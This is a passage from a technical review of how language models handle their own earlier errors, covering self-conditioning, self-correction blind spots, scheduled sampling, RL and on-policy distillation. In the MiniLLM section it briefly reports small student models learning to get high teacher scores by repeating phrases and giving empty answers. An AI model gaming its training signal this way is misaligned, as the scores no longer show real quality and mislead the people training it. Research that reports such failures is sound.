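Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the accumulated error as near-quadratic, which would put it close to the theoretical worst case, but their percentages suggest slower growth. If the excess over the level without accumulation rises in a straight line from zero to 61% at 512 tokens, then doubling the text from 256 to 512 tokens multiplies the accumulated error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth. The measured total at 512 tokens was less than twice the level without accumulation, whereas in the worst case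 it would have been hundreds of times that level.

They also explained how perplexity, the standard test score for language models, can hide the problem. It is calculated from the average loss per token on real text, so every prediction it measures follows a real prefix. In their data, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average mismatch on real prefixes, but only 0.40 with the mismatch per token in the model's own text.

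### Why the two results are closer than they look

Much of the disagreement comes from the length of text tested. If a 39% excess at 512 tokens had grown linearly, it would have been about 8% at 100 tokens, the longest prefix that He and colleagues tested. They also sampled the model's words at random, which avoids most of the loops that greedy search produces. He and colleagues measured error with distances that have a fixed maximum, whereas Arora and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. That logarithm can become very large when the model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the expert, so a few bad predictions can dominate the total. Both sets of results are consistent with a model that recovers from most mistakes, drifts slowly over several hundred tokens, and occasionally gets stuck permanently.

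Arora and colleagues compared the model with an expert that reads the same prefix, so the excess they found should reflect unfamiliarity rather than faithful continuation. If the expert would also continue a sloppy text sloppily, a model that does so has made no error. This holds only if the expert is reliable, though, and their expert, a copy of GPT-2 tuned on tidy articles, had no more practice with looping text than the model under test. The decoding results raise a further doubt. Evening out the probabilities puts more unlikely words into the text, which should have increased the excess if strange words were the main problem, but it gave the smallest excess. Repetitive text, in which each repeat makes another more likely, did the most harm.

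### Errors planted in a running sum

Both of these studies used small models and judged them by how much their text resembled Wikipedia. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models on a task with exact answers. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. A turn counts as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

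Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% chance of success per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on.

Accuracy could fall as a conversation gets longer because the model has more text to search through, or because that text contains more of its own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, any loss of accuracy had to come from length. Small models did lose accuracy in this condition, but models with over 200 billion parameters, including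 DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed almost perfect.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Larger models were no less susceptible, and according to a figure caption in the paper, scale even increases the effect. The models that had overcome the problem of length still did worse after a history of errors.

This pattern favours faithful continuation over unfamiliarity. Larger models usually handle unusual input better, so an effect of unfamiliarity should have shrunk with size. Larger models are also better at in-context learning, or picking up a task from examples in the prompt, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning may work this way. The prompt teaches the task with a few correct examples, and a history of 99 answers, half of them wrong, adds 99 examples of a different task. This explanation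 also fits the suspicion that the Wikipedia model recovered partly because it made little use of its prefix. Unfamiliarity may still play a part, since an artificial history may be odd in ways that the model's own never is, and 99 turns with a high share of wrong sums are probably rare in any training set.

Earlier mistakes did not have the same effect on reasoning models, which developers have trained with RL to write out a long chain of working before each answer. In reasoning mode, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to show their working did not stop their accuracy from falling as the share of planted errors rose.

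Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the reasoning models' scores stayed stable. RL may have made the models aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. Or the models may approach each turn afresh because the program deletes the working from earlier turns. Inspection showed that the working never referred back to earlier answers. Another experiment supports the idea that ignoring the history is enough: an ordinary model, Gemma3 12B, lasted longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. The stable scores don't show that reasoning models would recover from a mistake in the middle of their working. The errors they faced in this test were in the finished answers of earlier turns, and a mistake within the working is harder to ignore because the next line has to build on it.

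Telling the models to recheck earlier totals gave mixed results. Gemma models that showed their working improved in the early turns, but the checks lengthened the conversation until it soon filled the context window, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs by AI agents to see whether self-conditioning occurs outside this artificial task. They estimate that something similar appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks in a text-based world. They acknowledge that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it can't find a better approach, and the notes aren't enough to tell whether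 it would have done better with a history free of mistakes.

### The same error in the user's message and in the model's answer

A model that doesn't correct a mistake may simply not recognize it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) controlled for this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. Only the position of the marker separating the user's text from the model's changed. In Tsui's example, the question was 1+1 and the error was the statement that the answer is 3. The model corrected this statement at some length when it came from the user, but ended its answer without a correction when the statement was its own.

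Tsui built three sets of problems in this form. One has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers. Another has 1,313 school mathematics problems, for which GPT-4.1 wrote solutions with a reasoning error in them. The third has 448 solutions in which a language model had made a real mistake. The size of the gap is

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's text}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's text}}.$$

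The average blind spot over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. A model with that blind spot that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases after a user's error would reach it in only 28.4% after its own. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. On problems outside mathematics, such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects, the average was 62.8%.

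Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. A reduction of that size would bring the overall average blind spot down to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. So these models could correct most of the planted errors they had let stand. The method's practical usefulness also depends on how often "Wait" leads a model to abandon a correct answer.

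The gap could arise because the training data contains few examples of a writer correcting their own mistakes. General unfamiliarity with wrong statements can't explain it, because the same wrong statement appears in both conditions. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "However", in fine-tuning datasets. In the ordinary datasets he names, the typical answer contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 per answer. The ordinary datasets therefore offer few examples of self-correction, but probably many of an assistant correcting a user.

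The effect of "Wait" fits better with faithful continuation. One extra word hardly makes the text before it more familiar, but it changes what is likely to come next. Text usually ends after a confident answer, but adding "Wait" makes a correction likely because people usually take something back after writing it.

Tsui also examined the internal activations of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The activations differed between the two conditions along a consistent direction, and shifting them along that direction made the models correct more of the errors in their own text. This result links the failure to the role in which a statement appears. It doesn't show that a model recognises its own writing, because the statement's role and its place in the conversation always changed together, and Tsui limits his claim accordingly.

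These errors were also planted, and models found the mistakes they made unaided much harder to catch. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as part of the user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. A blind spot towards their own text was not the main obstacle for the other 90% or so, because the models missed those errors in the user's message too. They may not have known the right answer. The 64.5% figure therefore applies to errors that a model can recognise, and is weak evidence of how many of its everyday mistakes it could fix.

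### Speech and document search

The size of the problem also depends on the kind of output. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to remove background noise from speech. The models turn a noisy recording into tokens that stand for short pieces of sound, and predict the clean tokens one moment at a time. The researchers transcribed the results with a speech recogniser and counted the words that differed from the transcript of the clean recording. The table gives this word error rate for three ways of turning sound into tokens.

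| Sound tokens | True prefixes | Own prefixes | Own prefixes, after five final rounds of training without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3% | 37.5% | 24.0% |
| DAC | 27.3% | 56.0% | 31.7% |
| WavLM | 20.8% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

For EnCodec and DAC, the error rate roughly doubled when the model relied on its own earlier output. Della Libera and colleagues point out that these two systems predict several tokens for each moment in parallel, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong. Five passes through the data without teacher forcing closed between 70% and 85% of the gap, as the last column shows.

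However, the gap between the first two columns overstates the harm. He et al. warn that a true prefix can give away part of the answer. For example, a reference translation might begin "It is impossible" where the model would have written "We can't". Giving the model "It is" helps it match the reference, although its own version was just as good. In the speech test, the model has to recover the clean recording, and the true prefix contains that recording up to a moment before. Even a model that handled its own mistakes perfectly would therefore do somewhat better with the true prefix.

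In one kind of document search, by contrast, training on the model's own choices gave worse results. In *S²LMR*, Hu and Ji (2026) studied a retriever, a model that finds the passages in a long text needed to answer a question. It picks one passage at a time and adds it to the question before looking for the next, so its earlier picks serve as the prefix. Hu and Ji trained one version with the correct earlier passages, as in teacher forcing, and another with the passages the model itself had picked, some of which were wrong.

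The version trained on its own picks and the version trained on correct ones performed almost equally well at the text length used in training. As the number of candidate passages grew from 100 to 400,000, the failure rate at one step of the search rose from 0.4% to 10% for the version trained on its own picks, but stayed below 3% for the other. Hu and Ji conclude that wrong passages in the training prefixes did more harm than the mismatch they were meant to fix. Their evidence comes from a single artificial benchmark, with 100 questions at the largest size. Errors also have few chances to build up in a three-step search, and the better version made so few mistakes that its results provide little evidence about what happens after one.

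The opposite outcomes probably come from differences in the training targets. Each noisy piece of sound has one clean counterpart, so the right target is the same whatever the model predicted before. In a search, the most useful next passage can depend on what the retriever has already found, so the standard target may no longer make sense after a wrong pick. Neither comparison separates the two explanations. Training on its own prefixes made the speech model familiar with flawed input and also taught it that correct tokens should follow such input, and either could account for the improvement.

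### Tests that could separate the explanations

To test which explanation is right, we could keep the errors but change what they imply about the writer. In the running-sum task, the prompt could state that a faulty display had altered some of the earlier totals, so the wrong numbers would not be evidence of how careful the model's answers are. Accuracy should then recover if faithful continuation causes the drop, but stay low if unfamiliarity does, because the history is as strange as before. Tsui's comparison comes close to this, but moving an error into the user's message also puts it where a model has more often seen errors followed by corrections.

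Experimenters could get a cleaner answer by training small models from scratch on sums by invented writers. In one training set, every writer gets 10% of the steps wrong at random. In another, half of the writers make no errors and the other half get 20% of the steps wrong. Both sets contain the same share of errors, so both models become familiar with flawed prefixes. In the first set, an earlier error doesn't help predict whether the next step will be wrong. In the second, only careless writers make errors, so after a single error an accurate predictor should raise its expected error rate from 10% to 20%. If planted errors lowered accuracy only for the model trained on the second set, faithful continuation would be the cause. A third model, trained on sums without any errors, would show the effect of unfamiliarity alone, because it could not have learned from its training that careless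 writers exist.

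## How does a model learn from text it has written itself?

Training a model on its own text requires feedback on that text. In the methods below, the feedback comes from a reference text, a check on the finished answer, or another model's probabilities for each token.

### Scheduled sampling

In scheduled sampling, the prefix is a random mix of reference tokens and the model's own, while the target is always the reference token. The probability $q$ that the program adds the reference token to the prefix at a given position starts at 1, which is plain teacher forcing, and falls towards 0 as the model improves. When Bengio and colleagues made the random choice once per caption instead of once per token, the results were as poor as those of the model that saw only its own samples from the start. They suspect that early in training, several bad tokens in a row made one another worse. Scheduled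 sampling is also much slower than teacher forcing because, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out, the program has to build the prefix one token at a time.

Huszár (2015) raised a more serious objection in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showing that the method trains a model towards the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data. Suppose half of all texts read "New York" and the other half "Los Angeles", with one token per word. If the reference is "New York" and the model samples "Los" as the first token, the target for the second token is still "York", so the update makes "Los York" more likely.

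Now take all the cases in which the prefix is "New". In a share $q$ of them, the word came from the reference, and the target is always "York". In the rest, the model drew "New" without regard to the reference, so the target is "York" only half the time. The loss is lowest when

$$p(\text{York} \mid \text{New}) = q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}.$$

With $q = 1$ the model learns the right answer. With $q = 0.5$ it gives the correct second word a probability of 0.75, so a quarter of its texts will read "New Angeles" or "Los York". With $q = 0$ it learns how common each second word is and ignores the first word. Huszár proves that for any pair of tokens, as $q$ falls, the best solution moves from the true probabilities to a model that treats the two tokens as unrelated.

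A model that ignores its prefix recovers easily from its own mistakes, as He and colleagues noted about their Wikipedia test. Better recovery after scheduled sampling could therefore be a sign that the model has learned to ignore its prefix. Huszár guesses that the method did well on image captions because training stopped before the model reached this faulty solution.

The fault disappears if the input determines the output. If the prompt had asked for the largest city in the United States, "York" would be the right second word whatever the model had written first. Bengio and colleagues also tested a task close to this, in which the model turns a sentence into a tree of its grammatical parts and most sentences have only one correct tree. Scheduled sampling raised the F1 score, a measure of how much of the tree is right, from 86.5 to 88.1. But there were only 40,000 training sentences, so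 they could not tell whether the model had become better at handling its own mistakes or had memorised less.

### Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer

RL doesn't need a reference text. It needs a way to score a finished answer, for instance a program that compares the result with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. In a common form of RL for language models, each training step works as follows:

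1. Sample several answers to the same question from the current model.
2. Score each one, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. Raise the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage, and lower it for every token in the answers with a negative one.

Write $y_1, \dots, y_G$ for the answers to a question $x$ and $R_1, \dots, R_G$ for their scores. The update moves the parameters in the direction

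$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}), \qquad A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the direction that most increases a token's log-probability. Teacher forcing uses the same term for reference tokens, so this kind of RL resembles teacher forcing on the model's own answers, except that each answer has a weight, which can be negative.

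The method is called a policy gradient because the update follows, on average, the slope of the model's expected score. That slope is $\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y)$, which equals the average of $R(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)$ over answers that the model samples. Subtracting a fixed number from every score makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so $\sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y)$ is zero. The group average includes the answer's own score, so subtracting it makes the expected update a quarter smaller when there are four answers, but doesn't change its direction.

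Suppose the model answers the question 1+2+3 four times:

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1+2=3, 3+3=6, so 6 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 1+2=4, 4+3=7, so 7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1+2=3, 3+3=7, so 7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1+2=4, 4+3=7, wait, 1+2=3, 3+3=6, so 6 | 1 | +0.5 |

The model learns nothing about the first addition from this group. The first answer raises the probability of "3" after "1+2=", and the third lowers it by the same amount. The two answers that begin with "4" cancel in the same way. Later in the answers, the update does change the model: it favours "6" over "7" after "1+2=3, 3+3=", and "wait" over "so" after "1+2=4, 4+3=7,". Over many groups, training would also favour "3" at the first step, because answers that begin with it are right more often.

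This feedback is sparse. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, whether the answer has 20 tokens or 20,000, and training has to identify which tokens mattered by comparing many attempts. If every answer in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will produce at least one correct answer in only 3.9% of groups of four.

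Questions therefore have to be hard for the model but still within its reach. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of the Qwen open models chose 3,995 such questions with checkable answers. They trained on these using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which refines the steps above. Over 170 training steps, their largest model's score on AIME'24, a 30-question mathematics competition from 2024, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

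### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation replaces the single score with a teacher's judgement of every token, based on how likely the teacher would have been to write that token after the same prefix. At a prefix $s$, a common measure of the difference between the two models is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(s) = \sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid s)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v \mid s)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid s)},$$

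where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and otherwise positive. The sum is also the average of the log-ratio over tokens that the student samples, so the log-ratio of one sampled token is a noisy estimate of it. Thinking Machines uses that estimate in a recipe with four steps:

1. Load a teacher that can return log-probabilities for a given text.
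2. Sample rollouts from the student, and store the log-probability that it gave to each token it wrote.
3. Run the teacher once over each finished rollout to get its log-probabilities for the same tokens.
4. Subtract the student's log-probability from the teacher's, use the result as the token's advantage, and update the student with the same kind of step as in RL.

In the earlier answer "1+2=4, 4+3=7, so 7", suppose the student gave the first "4" a probability of 0.06 and the teacher gives it 0.001. The advantage of that token is $\log(0.001/0.06)$, about −4.1. If the student gave the first "7" a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.95, the advantage of that token is about +0.05. RL gave both tokens an advantage of −0.5.

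The frying-pan example from the first section shows the same pattern in a real rollout, with penalties on the misleading turns in the student's reasoning but none on its wrong final answer. The right answer is 0, because ice cubes melt in a hot pan. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, solved the problem correctly by itself, but gave a high probability to the wrong answer after reading the 4-billion-parameter student's reasoning. This looks like the faithful continuation described in the previous section, now in the teacher. In the Thinking Machines recipe, each token's advantage depends only on the two models' probabilities for that token, not on what follows. The student therefore learned to avoid the bad turn, but not to correct it afterwards. To teach correction, the teacher would have to give a high probability to something like "wait, the ice would melt" after the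 student's mistake.

### GKD and MiniLLM

Two papers from June 2023 brought this approach to language models. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated distillation as imitation learning with an expert that can answer questions, in the tradition of DAgger. Their method, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}[D] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[D],$$

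where $D$ is now any measure of the difference between teacher and student, averaged over the tokens of a text $y$. With $\lambda = 0$ the student trains only on a fixed collection of texts, and with $\lambda = 1$ only on its own.

Agarwal and colleagues distilled a teacher with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 to 800 million. All the students had already learned the task through supervised fine-tuning, because a teacher's feedback on gibberish is of little use. Training the students on their own text improved them 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems.

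GKD can measure the difference in either direction. Forward KL swaps the two models in the formula for $D(s)$ and becomes large when the student gives little probability to a token that the teacher considers likely. A student too small to copy everything the teacher does then spreads its probability widely, including over bad text. Reverse KL becomes large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. It pushes a small student towards fewer, safer continuations, which makes its output less varied.

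Huszár argued in 2015 that reverse KL suits models meant to produce convincing text. He considered it impractical because it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes, which a collection of texts can't supply. A teacher model can supply a substitute, since it assigns a probability to any text.

Reverse KL is now a common choice, but on-policy training doesn't require it. The student only has to write the prefixes. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best divergence depended on the task. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on science questions, and forward KL gave higher scores at most checkpoints. The two versions also estimated the divergence differently, so the direction of the KL may not explain the whole difference in scores.

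*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applied reverse KL to whole answers. A token's advantage also includes the log-ratios of all the tokens after it, so the student can learn that a word that seems fine leads to problems later. This made training less stable. The sums were noisy, and they favoured short texts so strongly that students began to give empty answers. Small students also learned to get high scores from the teacher by repeating phrases.

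Gu and colleagues reduced the noise by computing the immediate token's part exactly, over the whole vocabulary. To prevent the empty answers, they averaged the later parts over the length of the text. To discourage repetition, they drew each training token from a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student, which made the training slightly less on-policy. On an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4, a 7-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 76.4. Two standard forms of distillation gave 73.6 and 73.7, and the 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 79.0.

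Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that a low value always indicates behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. But the teacher may assign high probability to useless text, such as repeated phrases. Once a text has started to repeat itself, a good predictor gives further repetition a higher probability.

### How much does a teacher save?

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the best-known figures for on-policy distillation. The Qwen team first trained a student with 8 billion parameters on answers written by larger models. It then trained one copy of this student with RL and another with on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and coding questions.

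| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'24, at least one of 64 attempts right | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation (starting point) | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.0% | Not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

The student that learned from a teacher scored higher with about a tenth of the compute. Both copies trained on their own rollouts, so the difference between them reflects the denser feedback and the help of a stronger model, not the effect of on-policy training. This method also requires a teacher that has already been trained. The Qwen team used its two largest Qwen3 models, both of which had been through RL.

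The Qwen team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, because the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose after distillation but not after RL. The exam had only 30 questions, so the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is one question. The following year's exam also showed a one-question rise after distillation and none after RL.

Comparing on-policy distillation with further off-policy distillation from the same starting point would measure the benefit of on-policy training itself. Thinking Machines attempted this in a replication, but estimated the off-policy result rather than measuring it. It first trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger model, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24. It then compared ways of reaching about 70%.

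| Route from 60% | AIME'24 | Computing operations, teacher and student together | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on about 2 million prompts | About 70% | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Extrapolated from the trend up to 400,000 prompts |
| RL | 68% | Not given | Taken from the Qwen team's table |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | Score measured, operations calculated |

On these figures, on-policy distillation takes about a thirtieth of the computation that SFT does. If the teacher's answers already exist, SFT needs only the student's 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, and the difference falls to a factor of nine. Both ratios depend on the extrapolated row. The calculation also assumes a teacher with 32 billion parameters, although the run used one with 8 billion, which worked slightly better. Thinking Machines notes that other developers have taken models of this size past 70% with off-policy distillation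 alone, so the advantage of on-policy distillation here is that it needs less computation.

Another experiment isolates the effect of dense feedback. Thinking Machines trained the base model with RL for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps. The teacher had no advantage in size, since both started as the same base model. The RL run had to discover a good way of solving the problems, while the copy only had to learn it from the teacher.

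Dense feedback also lets a model learn more from each question. Thinking Machines distilled the same teacher using a single mathematics problem, with 256 new rollouts in each of 20 steps, and the student came close to the teacher's AIME'24 score. In RL, repeated training on one problem often leads a model to memorise the answer, whereas here the student was trained to match the teacher's choices across 5,120 different texts.

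These methods work best if the student already produces some text to which the teacher would assign a high probability. A student that never writes a kind of step gets no feedback on it. This is why the Qwen team and Thinking Machines both began with off-policy distillation, which can introduce words and methods that the student would not have produced on its own.

### The same model as teacher and student

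In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. Write $c$ for that information. The model writes an answer from the question alone, and then computes the probability of each token a second time with $c$ in view. The advantage of a token is

$$\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the model writes "1+2=4" and gives the "4" a probability of 0.06. With the solution "1+2=3, 3+3=6, so 6" in the prompt, that probability might drop to 0.002, so the advantage is about −3.4. The update makes what the model writes without the solution more like what it would write with the solution.

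*Self-Distilled Reasoner* uses a worked solution as the extra information, and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* uses a demonstration. It can also be an error message from a program. When it is a demonstration, the model still writes its own answer, and the demonstration only changes the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer afterwards. SFT on the same demonstration would train the model to reproduce the demonstrator's exact words.

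Self-distillation can only teach a model what it can pick up from its prompt. If the model can't use the solution, the two probabilities in the formula are the same, so the advantage is zero and the model doesn't change.

An earlier version of a model can also serve as the teacher, to restore skills that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat examples. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the document score further, to 41%. Chat examples written by Qwen3-8B itself preserved its chat skills better than examples from the larger Qwen3-32B. Thinking Machines also cites *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues, which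 found that on-policy RL causes less forgetting than off-policy training. But training a model on its own text can still damage its skills if the text stays fixed. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own samples, its instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate. This is probably because each update changes the model a little, so the samples soon come from an outdated version. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new text while the teacher stays the same.

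### Use in 2026 models

Several developers now use on-policy distillation to combine models. They first train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and conversation, often with RL. A single student model then answers questions from all the fields, and the specialist in each question's field acts as the teacher for that answer.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists this way. The developers say they avoided SFT on the specialists' answers because of exposure bias. Each specialist has 250 billion parameters, and all twelve don't fit on the processors at once, so the developers keep one loaded and swap in the others as needed.

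*Motif 3* (2026) distilled seven specialist teachers into one student. It turned off the checks on final answers, so the teachers' probabilities were the only feedback. The student wrote one answer per question, because token-by-token feedback doesn't require comparing several answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two teachers, one for reasoning and tool use and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

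The three projects differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. Motif 3's developers used only the teacher's probability for the token that the student wrote, as in the Thinking Machines recipe. The other two teams compared the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. This takes more memory, but it corrects the student's tendency to write "4" after "1+2=" even in rollouts where it happened to write "3".

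Other developers use similar methods, according to secondary accounts. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, whose developers can mix the teachers' feedback with scores for the final result, and DeepSeek-V4, which had more than ten teachers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers limited forgetting by using an earlier version of the student as a teacher for areas no specialist covered.

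Widespread use doesn't prove that the student has to write the text itself. *Branch and Consolidate* also cites work by Xie and colleagues (2026) in which developers fine-tuned the student only on the specialists' correct answers. That off-policy method can recover most of the gain if the specialists have not moved far from the student. In that case, the specialists' prefixes probably look much like the student's own.

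## Must a model practise on its own errors to learn to correct them?

In the frying-pan example, the student learned to avoid a misleading turn but not what to do after taking one. To learn correction, a model needs training text in which a mistake is followed by a repair. The easiest way to make such text is to plant mistakes in correct solutions, which requires no rollouts. If that worked, on-policy training would lose one of its main justifications.

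### Planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku

The idea of training on artificial errors comes from self-driving cars. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, by Wu, Kapur, Sahai and Russell, cites a driving program that drifted out of its lane after learning only from good driving. To fix this, its developers randomly shifted the camera's position during training and taught the program to steer back.

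Wu and colleagues tried the equivalent with language models. They replaced a step in a correct solution with a wrong version of the step, the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake", and the right version. They kept the wrong step in the prefix but left it out of the loss, so the model learned to write the admission and the correction without learning to write the error.

The two tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving a 4×4 Sudoku in which each move fills a cell that has only one possible number. In the training data, 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% had one to four errors at random places. The models were versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For comparison, a second copy of each model was trained only on correct solutions.

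The planted errors were realistic. Wu and colleagues inspected the mistakes that models made after training on correct solutions and wrote a program to imitate them. In half of the faulty additions, for instance, the program added or dropped a carry. They also collected 100 faulty multiplication solutions from each comparison model and had the program generate 10,000 errors for the step where the model went wrong. These included the model's exact mistake in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2.

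Even so, the training raised accuracy only a little. It added less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku it added about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and nothing for Gemma 3. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and had the error-trained models continue. The errors came either from the program or from the comparison model.

| Model and task | What the model did next | After a planted error | After a model-made error |
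|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Announced a mistake | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Announced a mistake | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Announced a mistake | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Announced it and wrote the right step | 99% | 40% |

In the best case, Qwen2.5 on multiplication, the model announced a mistake and then failed to fix it after 38% of the model-made errors. Wu and colleagues write that models that did this almost always repeated the original wrong step, but in this case repeats made up only a quarter of all failures to correct, which would be about 40% of the failures that followed an announcement. Sampling more randomly, or giving the correction more weight in the loss, made little difference to Qwen2.5.

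*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split between announcing an error and fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers that began off topic, admitted the error and then addressed the question. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on these answers, with the off-topic part left out of the loss, and then tested while changes to its internal activations steered it off topic. The more self-corrections the training data contained, the more often the model started again, but its new attempts succeeded no more often than before. However, the steering continued during those attempts and may have limited their quality whatever the model had learned.

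### Why a realistic error can still be the wrong one

Wu and colleagues first suspected that models miss model-made errors in multiplication because checking a step is about as hard as doing it. So they added Sudoku, where a move is easy to check against the rules. Qwen2.5 was even worse at recognising model-made errors there, so the difficulty of checking can't be the main cause. They conclude that the models learned to correct planted errors but not the context-dependent errors that models make themselves.

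This is compatible with the coverage check, which found that the planted errors included nearly all the real ones. The check compares only the wrong steps and ignores whether the model would have got them right. A program plants errors at random, so most of them fall on steps that the model would have got right, while the model's own errors all fall on steps that it got wrong. Suppose the model learns to work out each step again and announce a mistake if the result differs from what is written. If it gets 98% of steps right, this rule catches about 98% of planted errors but none of the model's own, because working out the step again gives the same wrong result.

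By a rough calculation, only about one planted error in 85 falls on a step that Qwen2.5 would get wrong itself. After training on correct solutions, the model solved 92% of the multiplications, and each solution has about seven steps. If its errors are spread evenly, it gets about 1.2% of steps wrong. Llama 3.2, by contrast, solved only 2% of the multiplications, so it would often have been unable to produce the right step after announcing a mistake.

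The rule can't explain everything, because Qwen2.5 still noticed 78% of the model-made errors in multiplication. But it explains why a model might repeat a mistake it has just announced, and it fits Tsui's finding that models missed about 90% of their uncorrected mistakes even when the mistakes appeared in the user's message.

On this explanation, the model-made errors were harder to catch because they fell on harder steps, and unfamiliarity may have mattered little. An experimenter could test this by planting artificial errors on exactly the steps the comparison model gets wrong. If the error-trained model missed these too, the difficulty would come from the steps rather than the kind of error.

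The experiment is also weaker evidence for on-policy training than its conclusion suggests. Wu and colleagues say their results help explain why on-policy RL has been "uniquely effective", but they did not run RL on either task. They also did not use imitation to train a model to correct its own errors, because they wanted to avoid sampling and checking rollouts. The model-made errors in their test came from the comparison model, so the tested model may not have made some of them itself.

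### A second attempt at the same problem

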